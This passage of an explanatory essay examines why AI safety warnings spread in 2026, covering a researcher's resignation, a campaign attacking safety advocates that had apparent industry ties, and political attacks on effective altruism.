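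Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives a simpler explanation for why the post spread so widely. AI researchers had resigned over safety before without attracting much attention, but by September the Hugging Face break-in and other news had already made people outside the industry nervous. He adds that "fear sells", which would help the most extreme estimates spread furthest whether or not anyone planned it.

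The campaign against the warnings also has financial interests behind it. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and found that the attacks jumped just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups allied with the industry. He also found prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss the fears as hype. Because Johnston searched for accounts spreading these attacks, his figures don't measure how common such links are among sceptics in general.

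Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Attacks on a movement's motives don't address its arguments, because people who benefit from fear of a danger can still be right that the danger is real.

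Warnings from people with nothing to sell are also hard to explain as marketing. Yampolskiy works at a university and wants a permanent ban on the most ambitious product the companies hope to build. The companies' own warnings deserve more suspicion. Outsiders can test them by watching which rules each company supports when a bill would delay its own models.
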